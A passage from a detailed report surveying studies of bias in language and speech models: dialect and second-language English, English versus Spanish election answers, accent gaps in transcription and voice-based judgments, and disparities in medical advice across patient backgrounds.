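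Researchers can instead start from real posts and translate them into standard English. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of paired tweets and found that the translations changed more than dialect. The translators had been asked to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. They had also been asked to keep most swear words, but in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the translation. A model that judges the writer of the original more harshly may therefore be reacting to profanity or informality. Well-known experiments on dialect prejudice, including some about criminal sentences, used the same tweets.

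Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, sort the flaws in fairness tests into four kinds: unrepresentative coverage, biased labels, stereotypes within the test items, and scoring that works differently for different groups. Researchers can control sentences built from templates, but these vary little. Natural text varies more but may already contain prejudice, which makes it hard to tell whether a skewed result comes from the model or the test. Most of the datasets cover only English.

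### Recent results for dialects and second-language English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 real tweets. A Gemini model translated each into standard English and then back into African American English, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Six open-weight models labeled each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of tweets got a different label in standard English than in the original.

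Translation can alter a tweet's meaning, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets whose back-translations kept the original label and sounded natural to the native speakers. For Gemma 3, the share of changed labels fell only from 15.1% to 13.4%. Translation errors therefore seem to explain little of that model's inconsistency.

All six models also tended to continue African American English text in standard English, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". A user might welcome that in a cover letter but probably not in a message to a friend. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses the dialect.

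Other varieties of English have received less attention. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models on nine national varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Even leading models averaged only about 70% accuracy at identifying the variety and at choosing a reply that suited it. It is unclear how much this harms users, since a chatbot can answer a Scottish user's question correctly without recognizing Scottish English.

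*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested second-language English by having a model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English at different levels of skill. It gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Improving one aspect of the English by one step on a four-step scale raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The answers did not repeat spelling mistakes in the requests, but requests with poorer vocabulary or organization tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

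Part of this gap is to be expected, because one of the aspects was content, and the instructions for its lowest level asked for vague or off-topic ideas. Any reader would struggle with a vaguer request. Spelling and punctuation are a fairer test, and they also affected the scores. But when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar was associated with lower scores. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human judges (0.55).

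A model may also judge the writer instead of answering a question. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated emails by learners of Japanese lower than emails by native writers, though generally by a smaller margin than human raters did. This gap would matter most if an employer used such ratings to choose among applicants.

### Auditing a finished chatbot

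Most of these experiments query a model directly, but a company's chatbot adds its own instructions, data and filters. Harvey and colleagues designed an audit that needs no access beyond the ability to send messages:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to query it.
2. Collect requests that its users might realistically make.
3. Rewrite the requests in the dialects of interest.
4. Send them and define what counts as a good response.
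5. Compare the quality of the responses across dialects.

The definition of quality depends on the product. A shopping assistant that withholds an answer has failed, but a tutor may be right to make a student work it out.

The researchers tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then in beta. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects. They also made versions without capitals or punctuation and versions with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Typing errors made the disparities worse.

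African American and Singaporean English often omit the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus tended to respond to such questions by searching for other jackets, although the answer was on the page the user was viewing. It failed on 25 of 36 prompts without the verb (69%) and on 6 of 108 otherwise identical prompts with it (6%). A problem this specific should be fairly easy to fix. Harvey and colleagues caution that because a program wrote the prompts, the audit shows bias against text with these features, not directly against Black Americans or Singaporeans.

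Typing hundreds of questions into a phone is slow, so they also built an imitation of Rufus using GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions they found online. It matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether a reply expressed uncertainty. The imitation could not look up products, so it could not reveal the jacket error.

### The same question in English and Spanish

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research organization, tested chatbots' answers to questions about voting. In June, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) put the same questions to six models in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five that contained a disputed or misleading claim. The models gave 2,400 answers in total.

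On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or false answers were more common in Spanish (18%, compared with 12% in English), but omissions accounted for about 64% of the gap. A Spanish answer might give the basic rule but leave out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The omissions were not due to shorter answers, since the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", the share of complete answers was 35 percentage points lower in Spanish.

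Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap (89% in English, 82% in Spanish), while Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each fell by more than 20 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, which is based on 900 answers in each language. GPT-5.5's 7-point gap is based on 150 answers per language and could be partly due to chance, particularly as ISD ran each question only once.

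The models refuted false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. But one in six of these Spanish answers linked to no source, compared with about 3% in English. On the ordinary questions, answers without sources were much less likely to be complete, especially in Spanish. This suggests that models may search the web less often for Spanish speakers, although the study did not isolate that cause.

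The ten states had recent rule changes or disputes, so the accuracy figures may be lower than they would be for the whole country. ISD also queried five of the six models through developer connections, which can lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. An earlier test, by Proof News and Factchequeado in 2024, also found a language gap, with errors in more than half of the Spanish answers about elections and 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024).

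Changing the language of a question does not always lower accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Accuracy in English minus accuracy in Persian ranged from −0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. No difference was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a gap smaller than 5 or 6 points. Each model still answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other.

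The format may partly explain why the two studies differ. The engineering exam is multiple choice, so a model cannot lose marks for omitting information such as a deadline. The exam also tests knowledge that is the same everywhere, while election rules vary by state and year. A model that does equally well on multiple-choice questions in two languages may still give less useful advice in one of them.

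### Follow-up questions and consequences

Nearly all these tests score a single reply to a single message, but a real user can ask a follow-up question. ISD's results suggest that doing so could often produce a missing detail. In Utah, mail voters must write a four-digit identifier on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 did. However, a voter who has never heard of the rule would not know to ask about it.

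Zhou and colleagues argue that the extra effort is itself a disadvantage, because users who get worse first answers have to spend more time correcting them. Longer conversations can also make answers worse, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that a model may drift toward a user's false belief. Stored memories add another difference between tests and ordinary use. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to include them in tests by having ChatGPT users paste 13 set questions into their own accounts.

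None of these experiments followed a person who acted on an answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they did not measure effects on real users, and ISD did not record whether anyone missed a deadline or lost a vote. To estimate that harm, researchers would need to know how many Spanish speakers ask chatbots about voting, how many rely on the answer and what they would otherwise have read. An incomplete answer does more damage if it replaces a good Spanish guide from the county than if the county publishes only in English.

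## Tests of speech recognition and spoken assessment across accents

Many systems use a speech recognizer to turn a recording into text and then pass only the text to a language model, which removes most of the information about the speaker's accent, pitch and pace. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so the voice itself can affect the answer. A system that transcribes every accent equally well may still treat the speakers differently, so researchers have to test transcription and treatment separately.

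### Counting the errors in a transcript

Suppose a patient says, "I do not take the blue pills with food anymore", and a recognizer transcribes this as, "I do take the blue bills with some food anymore". It has deleted "not", substituted "bills" for "pills" and inserted "some". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

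The best-known comparison of racial groups is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). They tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recognizer was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. An error rate of at least 50%, which makes a transcript close to useless, occurred in more than 20% of the Black speakers' snippets and fewer than 2% of the white speakers' snippets.

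The two sets of interviews came from different collections, so topics and recording conditions may also have differed. To reduce that problem, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the whole gap.

Some errors come from particular sounds. Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". According to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), an earlier study of four ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest found that this feature contributed to more errors on African American English than any other feature. Recognizers also make more errors around a grammatical feature, the habitual "be", as in "she be working", which describes something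 a person does regularly.

These systems are at least five years old, but research still finds a gap in the same direction. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, reports that studies consistently find higher word error rates for speakers of the dialect. It also notes that the dialect varies by region, age and gender, so a recognizer may work much worse for some speakers of the dialect than for others.

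### Newer recognizers and other speakers

The gaps are less uniform in recent audio models. *AHELM* (2025) tested 14 of them and found a statistically significant difference between groups of speakers in the transcripts of Gemini 2.5 Pro (*p* = 0.01), but not in those of most other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked first on five of the ten qualities measured, so a model can perform well in many areas and still show a gap between groups. The *p*-value means that a gap this large would be unlikely if the model were equally accurate for all groups. It does not measure how many extra errors anyone would notice.

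*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* found that Siri's and Google Assistant's accuracy for people who speak English as a second language varied with the speaker's first language, while human transcribers showed no such bias. This weakens the defense that the systems are less accurate for some accents because those accents are harder to understand. The samples were small, though, with 12 speakers in one and 60 in another.

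A test with artificial voices found almost no difference in transcription accuracy between accents. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used a voice-cloning program to produce the same questions in six accents and had three audio models transcribe some of them. The table shows the word error rates.

| Accent | OmniVinci | Qwen3-Omni | LFM2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
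| Southern British | 9.1% | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| Mainstream American | 8.0% | 6.2% | 33.2% |
| Latin American | 7.3% | 7.3% | 43.1% |
| Chinese | 8.3% | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Eastern European | 5.8% | 5.8% | 57.4% |
| Indian | 8.4% | 8.0% | 116.2% |

OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni made the most errors on British English and the fewest on Eastern European English, the reverse of what most people would expect. LFM2-Audio sometimes answered questions instead of transcribing them, which pushed its error rate for Indian English above 100%. The test used cloned voices reading prepared questions, which are probably easier to transcribe than a nervous person talking in a noisy room, and cloning may soften an accent. The result shows that OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni can handle a range of accents in good conditions, but it doesn't establish that they do so in a clinic.

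Speech disabilities remain a harder problem. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collected recordings from more than 500 people with conditions that affect speech and used them in a 2025 competition. The best entry had a word error rate of about 8%. But only 12 of the 22 teams made fewer errors than an older version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, even though they could train on the project's recordings. Age is hard to separate from disability in this kind of data because strokes and Parkinson's disease become more common with age.

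### Invented text in transcripts

Some recognizers also write sentences that nobody spoke. Whisper, somewhat like a language model, predicts the next piece of text from the audio and the text it has already produced. When the audio contains little speech, it can continue with plausible text.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often the speech recognition system Whisper invents text. They used recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a comparison group without it. In 2023, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The researchers judged about 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or made up facts about a person. Inventions were more likely in segments with longer stretches of silence, and people with aphasia pause more.

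The difference between the groups is half a percentage point, much smaller than the racial gap in ordinary errors. But an invented sentence can do more harm than a garbled word, which readers can usually spot, because it is fluent and gives them no reason to doubt it. Invented text also has little effect on the word error rate, since ten invented words in a 1,000-word interview raise it by only one percentage point.

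The researchers ran the affected recordings again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the system, and most of the invented passages did not recur. That is encouraging about the failures they had found, but rerunning the same recordings cannot reveal new failures in others.

### Software that listens to medical consultations

Doctors increasingly use software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists clinical notes, job interviews and school reading tests among the areas where errors on accented speech could have consequences. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool from the company Nabla that relied on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the note could not check it against the recording.

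Language models can turn transcripts of medical visits into notes, but few published tests compare these notes by the patient's race, accent or disability. Tests of speech recognizers don't fill the gap, because the language model can correct a recognizer's error or add further errors based on it. The model will probably correct "blue bills" to "blue pills", but if the recognizer drops a "not", the transcript may contain no sign of the mistake. The doctor may then catch the mistake or sign the note without reading it. A useful test would compare finished notes with recordings for each group of patients, and count omissions as well as false statements.

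More direct evidence comes from research on software that screens speech for signs of dementia. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) compared people in the UK who speak only English with people who also speak another language. None of the multilingual participants had a cognitive impairment, so any the software flagged were false alarms. The software used both the sound of the speech and the words in an automatic transcript, so a hesitation over an English word, an unfamiliar vowel or a transcription error could push a healthy person's score toward impairment.

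Because of the same limitation, the experiment could not show whether the software misses dementia in multilingual patients. A false alarm leads to worry and further tests, while a missed case delays care.

### Accurate transcripts and unequal judgments

A language model can put a speaker at a disadvantage even when the transcript is perfect. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had language models score transcripts of job interviews from Britain and India. The Indian transcripts received lower scores, even without identifying details, and the gap was associated with features such as sentence complexity. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts made no significant difference. The British and Indian transcripts came from different people giving different answers, so some of the gap could reflect the quality of the answers. But sentence complexity may also act as a proxy for national origin.

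Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues isolated the effect of voice by having their cloned voices speak the same words. They wrote 40 questions of the kind people ask an assistant, generated them in six accents with a male and a female voice for each, and added versions with hesitations. The three audio models produced 2,880 replies. A Gemini model then rated the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, with no information about which voice had prompted it.

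On these ratings, accent had no significant overall effect (*p* = 0.33). Most replies scored 3, which left little room for differences to appear. When the Gemini model compared replies to two accents, those to the Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, not counting ties. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.007).

The researchers also asked 18 people to pick the most and least helpful of four replies. They used 420 such choices to estimate a "worth" for each accent. The chance that a reply to one accent beats a reply to another is the first accent's worth divided by the sum of both worths. The worth was 0.202 for American English and 0.114 for Eastern European English, so in a direct comparison people would prefer the reply to the American voice about 64% of the time (0.202 ÷ 0.316). Replies to the Chinese-accented voices also did significantly worse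 than replies to the American ones. Replies to Indian English had the highest worth, 0.249, so the models did not consistently favor native speakers.

The weaker replies were shorter and vaguer, but seldom rude or wrong. A user who saw only one reply would have had nothing to compare it with. Replies to the Eastern European woman's voice were the least helpful on average, scoring 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the British woman's. OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio produced all but four of the 879 low-rated replies. The other four came from Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models.

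The experiment cloned only one person's voice for each combination of accent and sex, which limits what it can establish about accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that the difference for the "Eastern European woman" could have been caused by that speaker's pitch, her pace or a flaw in the cloning. Solving this would require more voices for each combination, because adding questions would still test the same speakers.

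### Profiling by voice

An audio model may also draw conclusions about the speaker. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people instead of synthetic speech. In one set, 406 people, who had six first languages among them, read the same English paragraph. In another, 24 people read the same 400 sentences. Twelve audio models then suggested hobbies for the speaker, wrote them a story about an imaginary person, cast them in a film, profiled them as a luxury shopper, or assessed them as a job candidate.

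The researchers measured how much the answers varied between groups on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 100, for no overlap. For example, if a model recommends hiking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and cooking to everyone else, the score is 20. The table gives the average score across the models and the number of models, out of 12, in which accent had a statistically significant effect.

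| Task | Average, 406 speakers | Significant | Average, 24 speakers | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Writing a story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Casting a film | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Assessing a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

Random variation alone produces a score above 0, so a high score is not always significant. One Gemma model's score of 16.4 for hobbies among the 406 speakers, for example, was not significant. Lin and colleagues compared each score with the scores they got after randomly reassigning speakers to groups, which is a stricter test than treating every recording as independent.

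The effect was smallest in the job-candidate task, which had the most at stake. The same was true for sex, where the average was 1.9 for job candidates and 14.0 for hobbies. In the hobby task, one model steered women toward cooking and yoga and men toward hiking and martial arts.

These results don't show that audio models assess applicants fairly. The 406 people read out a request to pick up some groceries and a toy frog, not an answer to an interview question. A model with nothing to assess may give everyone the same bland rating, which could explain why four of the 12 models scored exactly 0. All the speakers in the accent tests were also non-native, so a model that marked them all down by the same amount relative to native speakers would have scored 0 too. The score measures only the size of the differences between groups, so it doesn't show which group got the better assessments.

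### Why some tests find little effect

In most multiple-choice tests, accent has little effect on accuracy. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer spoken exam questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80.1% of questions correctly when they were read in an American accent, 79.5% in an Indian accent and 79.4% in a British accent, averaged over two voices and two orderings of the options. Reversing the order of the options lowered its accuracy by up to 6.75 percentage points, and changing the language to Chinese or Korean lowered it by about 17.

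A model that has to choose A, B, C or D can't give a vaguer answer, so the task leaves little room for the kind of gap that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found. Every recording in Wei and colleagues' test also came from a Gemini speech generator instructed to use particular accents. These synthetic accents may be milder and more uniform than the speech of people who grew up in Delhi or Seoul.

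Results also differ between models given the same recordings. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested American and British accents on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some questions came with enough information to answer them, and for others the correct response was that there wasn't enough. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy differed between the accents by at most three percentage points on every topic. LLaMA-Omni was almost as steady on most topics. But on questions combining race and economic status, it answered 63% of the answerable ones correctly when asked in a British accent and 39% in an American one. On the unanswerable ones, it scored 84% in the British accent and nearly 100% in the American one. The American voice seems to have made it less likely to give a definite answer, which lowered its accuracy on answerable questions and raised it on unanswerable ones.

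Sample size explains some of the apparent disagreement. *RedVox* (2026), which examined unsafe and unfair replies to spoken requests, found statistically significant bias against non-native speakers of English in six of eight models. For most of them the effect was negligible, below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It would therefore be accurate to report either that most of the models were biased or that the bias hardly mattered. The study found no consistent difference between men and women.

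*MMA-ASIA* (2025) found that an accent can sometimes improve a model's performance. On questions about particular countries, Qwen did 2.8% better with an Indonesian accent and 3.6% better with a Japanese accent than with standard English. The researchers think that models have learned to associate an accent with the places and names that tend to come up alongside it. The same association could do harm in other settings, for example if a model favors answers about Japan when someone with a Japanese accent asks about taxes in Ohio.

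Delivery can also distort scores in interviews and language tests. Models that judge written answers often give longer ones higher scores regardless of quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) extends this concern to speech, where a model may respond to volume, length or emotional delivery instead of the quality it is supposed to rate. Volume depends partly on the microphone, while pace and liveliness vary with culture, disability and nerves.

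Most of these experiments keep the words identical, which also removes much of what distinguishes real speakers. A second-language speaker may choose simpler words and pause to find them, and a deaf applicant, like the one who filed a complaint over a video interview, may be unable to hear the questions. Field experiments with AI interviewers follow real applicants instead.

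## Controlled experiments on medical advice and patient records

A vignette is a short written account of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Health researchers have long used vignettes to study how doctors and nurses make decisions, and they now use them for paired tests of language models. For example, researchers might give a model three versions of the same stomach pain case, one describing the patient as wealthy, one describing the patient as homeless, and a control with no personal description.

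A consistent difference in the advice does not show that anyone is worse off, because a scan or a referral helps some patients and does others more harm than good.

### Emergency and stomach complaints

In one of the largest vignette experiments, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 versions of the patient. The trade publication TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the versions consisted of 31 identities and a control. Mount Sinai, the New York institution that ran the study, reported in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. That is about six from each model for each version of a case.

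The models occasionally changed their advice about how urgently to see a patient, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to evaluate their mental health when only the patient's background changed. Some models recommended mental health evaluations because of the patient's background, without a medical reason. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

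Statistical significance is not very informative in an experiment this large. Each of the 32 versions accounts for about 53,000 recommendations, so even a gap between 20% and 20.6% would be significant if the recommendations were independent.

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, also found that a patient's background changed mental health recommendations. They had an OpenAI model write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Each case had a control version and 33 versions that described the patient's background. Ten models answered four questions about each version: whether the bowel disease was functional, whether the patient needed more tests, whether to perform an endoscopy, and whether to refer the patient for mental health care. The 136,000 answers differed most on mental health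 referrals.

The table shows some of the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means a referral was more likely than in the control version. The last column converts each ratio into a referral rate, based on an assumed control rate of 20%.

| Description of the patient | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Rate if the control rate was 20% |
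|---|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 | 29% |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 | 27% |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 | 27% |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 | 27% |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 | 26% |

Unhoused patients of every race were more likely to get a referral than the control patient, though nothing in the symptoms called for the extra referrals. A doctor might defend the referrals, since mental illness is more common among homeless people and psychological therapy helps some people with bowel disorders. But a patient whose pain seems psychological may wait longer for someone to find a physical cause. Levartovsky and colleagues compared each version only with the control, so their results can't show whether the models referred too many unhoused patients or too few of everyone else.

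### Too much care and too little

To answer that question, researchers need a reference standard, meaning a judgment by qualified clinicians of what each case requires. Suppose clinicians decide that 40 of 100 patients need a CT scan. A model then reads every case twice, once with a high-income patient and once with a low-income patient, and gives these recommendations:

| | High income | Low income |
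|---|---|---|
| Scan needed and recommended | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Scan not needed but recommended | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| All scans recommended | 50 | 35 |

The model makes different errors for each income group, although the totals alone suggest that it just works better for richer patients. Low-income patients miss seven scans they need, compared with two for high-income patients. High-income patients get 12 scans they don't need, compared with two for low-income patients, and each of these exposes someone to radiation and the risk of a false alarm.

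The Mount Sinai researchers compared the models' recommendations with a baseline set by physicians and with each model's answers to the control version, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Without the physicians' baseline, a gap in imaging between rich and poor patients could mean missed disease among the poor, needless scans among the rich, or both.

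### Differences with a medical reason

Some differences in a model's predictions between groups are correct. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, give the example of predicting who will die within a year. People over 90 face a higher risk than younger people, so a good model should predict death more often for them. Demographic parity, which would require the model to predict death at the same rate for every age group, is therefore a poor test of fairness for this task.

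Real differences in disease rates justify different advice only if the model has the rates roughly right. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models to invent patients for teaching medical students, then compared them with national survey data. Men made up 79.2% of the hypertension patients that Baidu's Ernie invented, but 42.4% of those in the survey. None of the patients that Baichuan invented belonged to an ethnic minority, although minorities accounted for 10.3% of the real hypertension patients.

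Other supposed differences between groups are false. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites an earlier finding that four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine. Advice based on such a claim is wrong even when the model applies the claim consistently.

It can be hard to tell whether a difference in a model's answers is medically justified. Chan and Kwek (2025), in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, asked GPT-4o mini which of two groups had the higher risk of heart disease or stroke. It always named Black or South Asian patients over white ones, whether or not the question mentioned another risk factor such as smoking. It usually named men over women, but rated them equally when the question mentioned depression. Heart disease rates do differ by sex and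 ethnicity, so these answers are not necessarily wrong, and the test had no reference standard to check them against. The model mostly gave the same answer in all three runs of each question, but the researchers had set its randomness to zero, so this consistency is weak evidence that the answers were right.

Group averages are most useful when a doctor knows little else about a patient. Men have a higher average risk of a heart attack than women, but this matters less once a blood test has shown damage to a woman's heart. Researchers can test whether a model's answers reflect this by varying both the patient's identity and the amount of medical information. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design with 100 synthetic emergency cases in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*.

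### Random variation between runs

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different advice for the same patient. If a model changes its advice in 8 of 100 cases when a researcher repeats the question, and in 11 of 100 when the researcher changes the patient's race, then race accounts for only about three of the 11 changes. A researcher who compared only one answer for each race would wrongly attribute all 11 to race.

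Repeating the question solves this problem, but researchers also need a variety of cases. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans, 100 for each of 96 patient profiles. Every plan was for the same scene, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. With so many repeats, the differences are unlikely to be random, but the results might not hold for a different scene. The gastroenterology experiment used 100 cases but collected only one answer from each model to each question. Random variation largely averages out across so many cases, but single answers can't show how stable the advice was in any one case.

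GPT-4 was 33% more likely to mention pain and medication for elderly patients than for the comparison group, and 62% more likely to mention family support. It was 10% less likely to suggest changing the surroundings of low-income patients than those of high-income patients. Some of these differences may be sensible, since an older patient may need more help from relatives.

Two experienced cardiology nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for completeness, safety and how well they would work in practice. The average was 4.47, and no group did worse on all three measures. Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than those for middle-income patients. Plans for city dwellers were more complete than those for rural patients but slightly less safe. Women were at the clearest disadvantage, with plans that scored 0.34 points lower for safety than men's. That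 gap looks small on a five-point scale, but it is about 70% of the standard deviation of the safety scores.

Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have written simpler, more directive plans for poorer patients and that the nurses found these more usable, but they did not test this explanation. The plans that left out a topic more often were not the ones nurses rated worse, so counting the topics in a plan is a poor substitute for judging its quality.

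### A test with repeated runs and an expert standard

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan 19 cases from a teaching collection of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had 32 versions, covering every combination of two sexes, two ethnic categories, two education levels, two income levels, and insured or uninsured. The researchers ran each version 25 times on each model, producing 45,600 answers, and compared the diagnoses with a list ranked by experts.

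Changing at least one trait significantly changed where the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Sex mattered in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two. But the models did not consistently do worse for any one group. In a case of acid reflux, for example, they ranked the correct diagnosis higher for women (average position 3.2, versus 4.0 for men), but ranked a blood clot in the lungs, a more dangerous possibility, higher for men (5.7, versus 6.4 for women).

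Such shifts could still harm individual patients. When the correct diagnosis was a panic attack, the models included it among their top three diagnoses for 53.3% of patients with little education and 31.8% of university graduates. An average over many cases can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions may offset each other.

The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of the difference came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal of treatment, because uninsured patients in China are less able to pay. Recommendations for advanced imaging did not differ significantly, whereas the Mount Sinai experiment found a gap by income. The two studies used different models, cases and countries, so the results do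 not contradict each other.

### Spelling, tone and gender in patients' messages

Patients rarely list their income and ethnicity when they write to a doctor, but they do make typing errors, exaggerate and sound unsure. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features of a message change a model's advice. The study used 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. It excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, for which a patient's sex is medically relevant.

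The researchers altered each message in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic ("colorful") wording. They also swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender. Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The researchers recorded whether the advice in each answer was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or something similar.

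The researchers ran every message three times to measure how often the advice changed through random variation alone. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the advice changed when the message was altered. The last two columns count only advice that was wrong according to clinicians' own answers.

| Alteration | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Wrongly not told to see a clinician |
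|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

All of these figures are statistically significant except the 1.1 for typos. Colorful wording did the most harm. For every 100 patients whose case had a clinician's answer, it led the models to tell about six more to stay at home when they needed care.

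Overall accuracy did not change, so the models must have corrected about as many mistakes as they added. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed a problem. The new mistakes may matter more than the corrections if a missed illness is worse than an unnecessary appointment, as it often is, depending on the illness.

When the question was whether to see a clinician, women fared worse than men on most alterations. Extra spaces, for instance, led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. When the question was whether to manage the condition at home, the advice to men was less stable, but the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often than they did men. The gaps were similar when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. Removing gender markers such as "Mrs." from a message may therefore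 do little to prevent unequal treatment.

The alterations also lowered accuracy in simulated conversations, where four models had to diagnose patients from 1,333 cases. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points for every alteration and type of conversation. Swapping a patient's gender lowered it about as much as typing in capital letters, which suggests that the models are sensitive to changes in the text generally rather than biased about gender in particular. Gourabathina and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and do not claim that a given alteration will always make advice worse.

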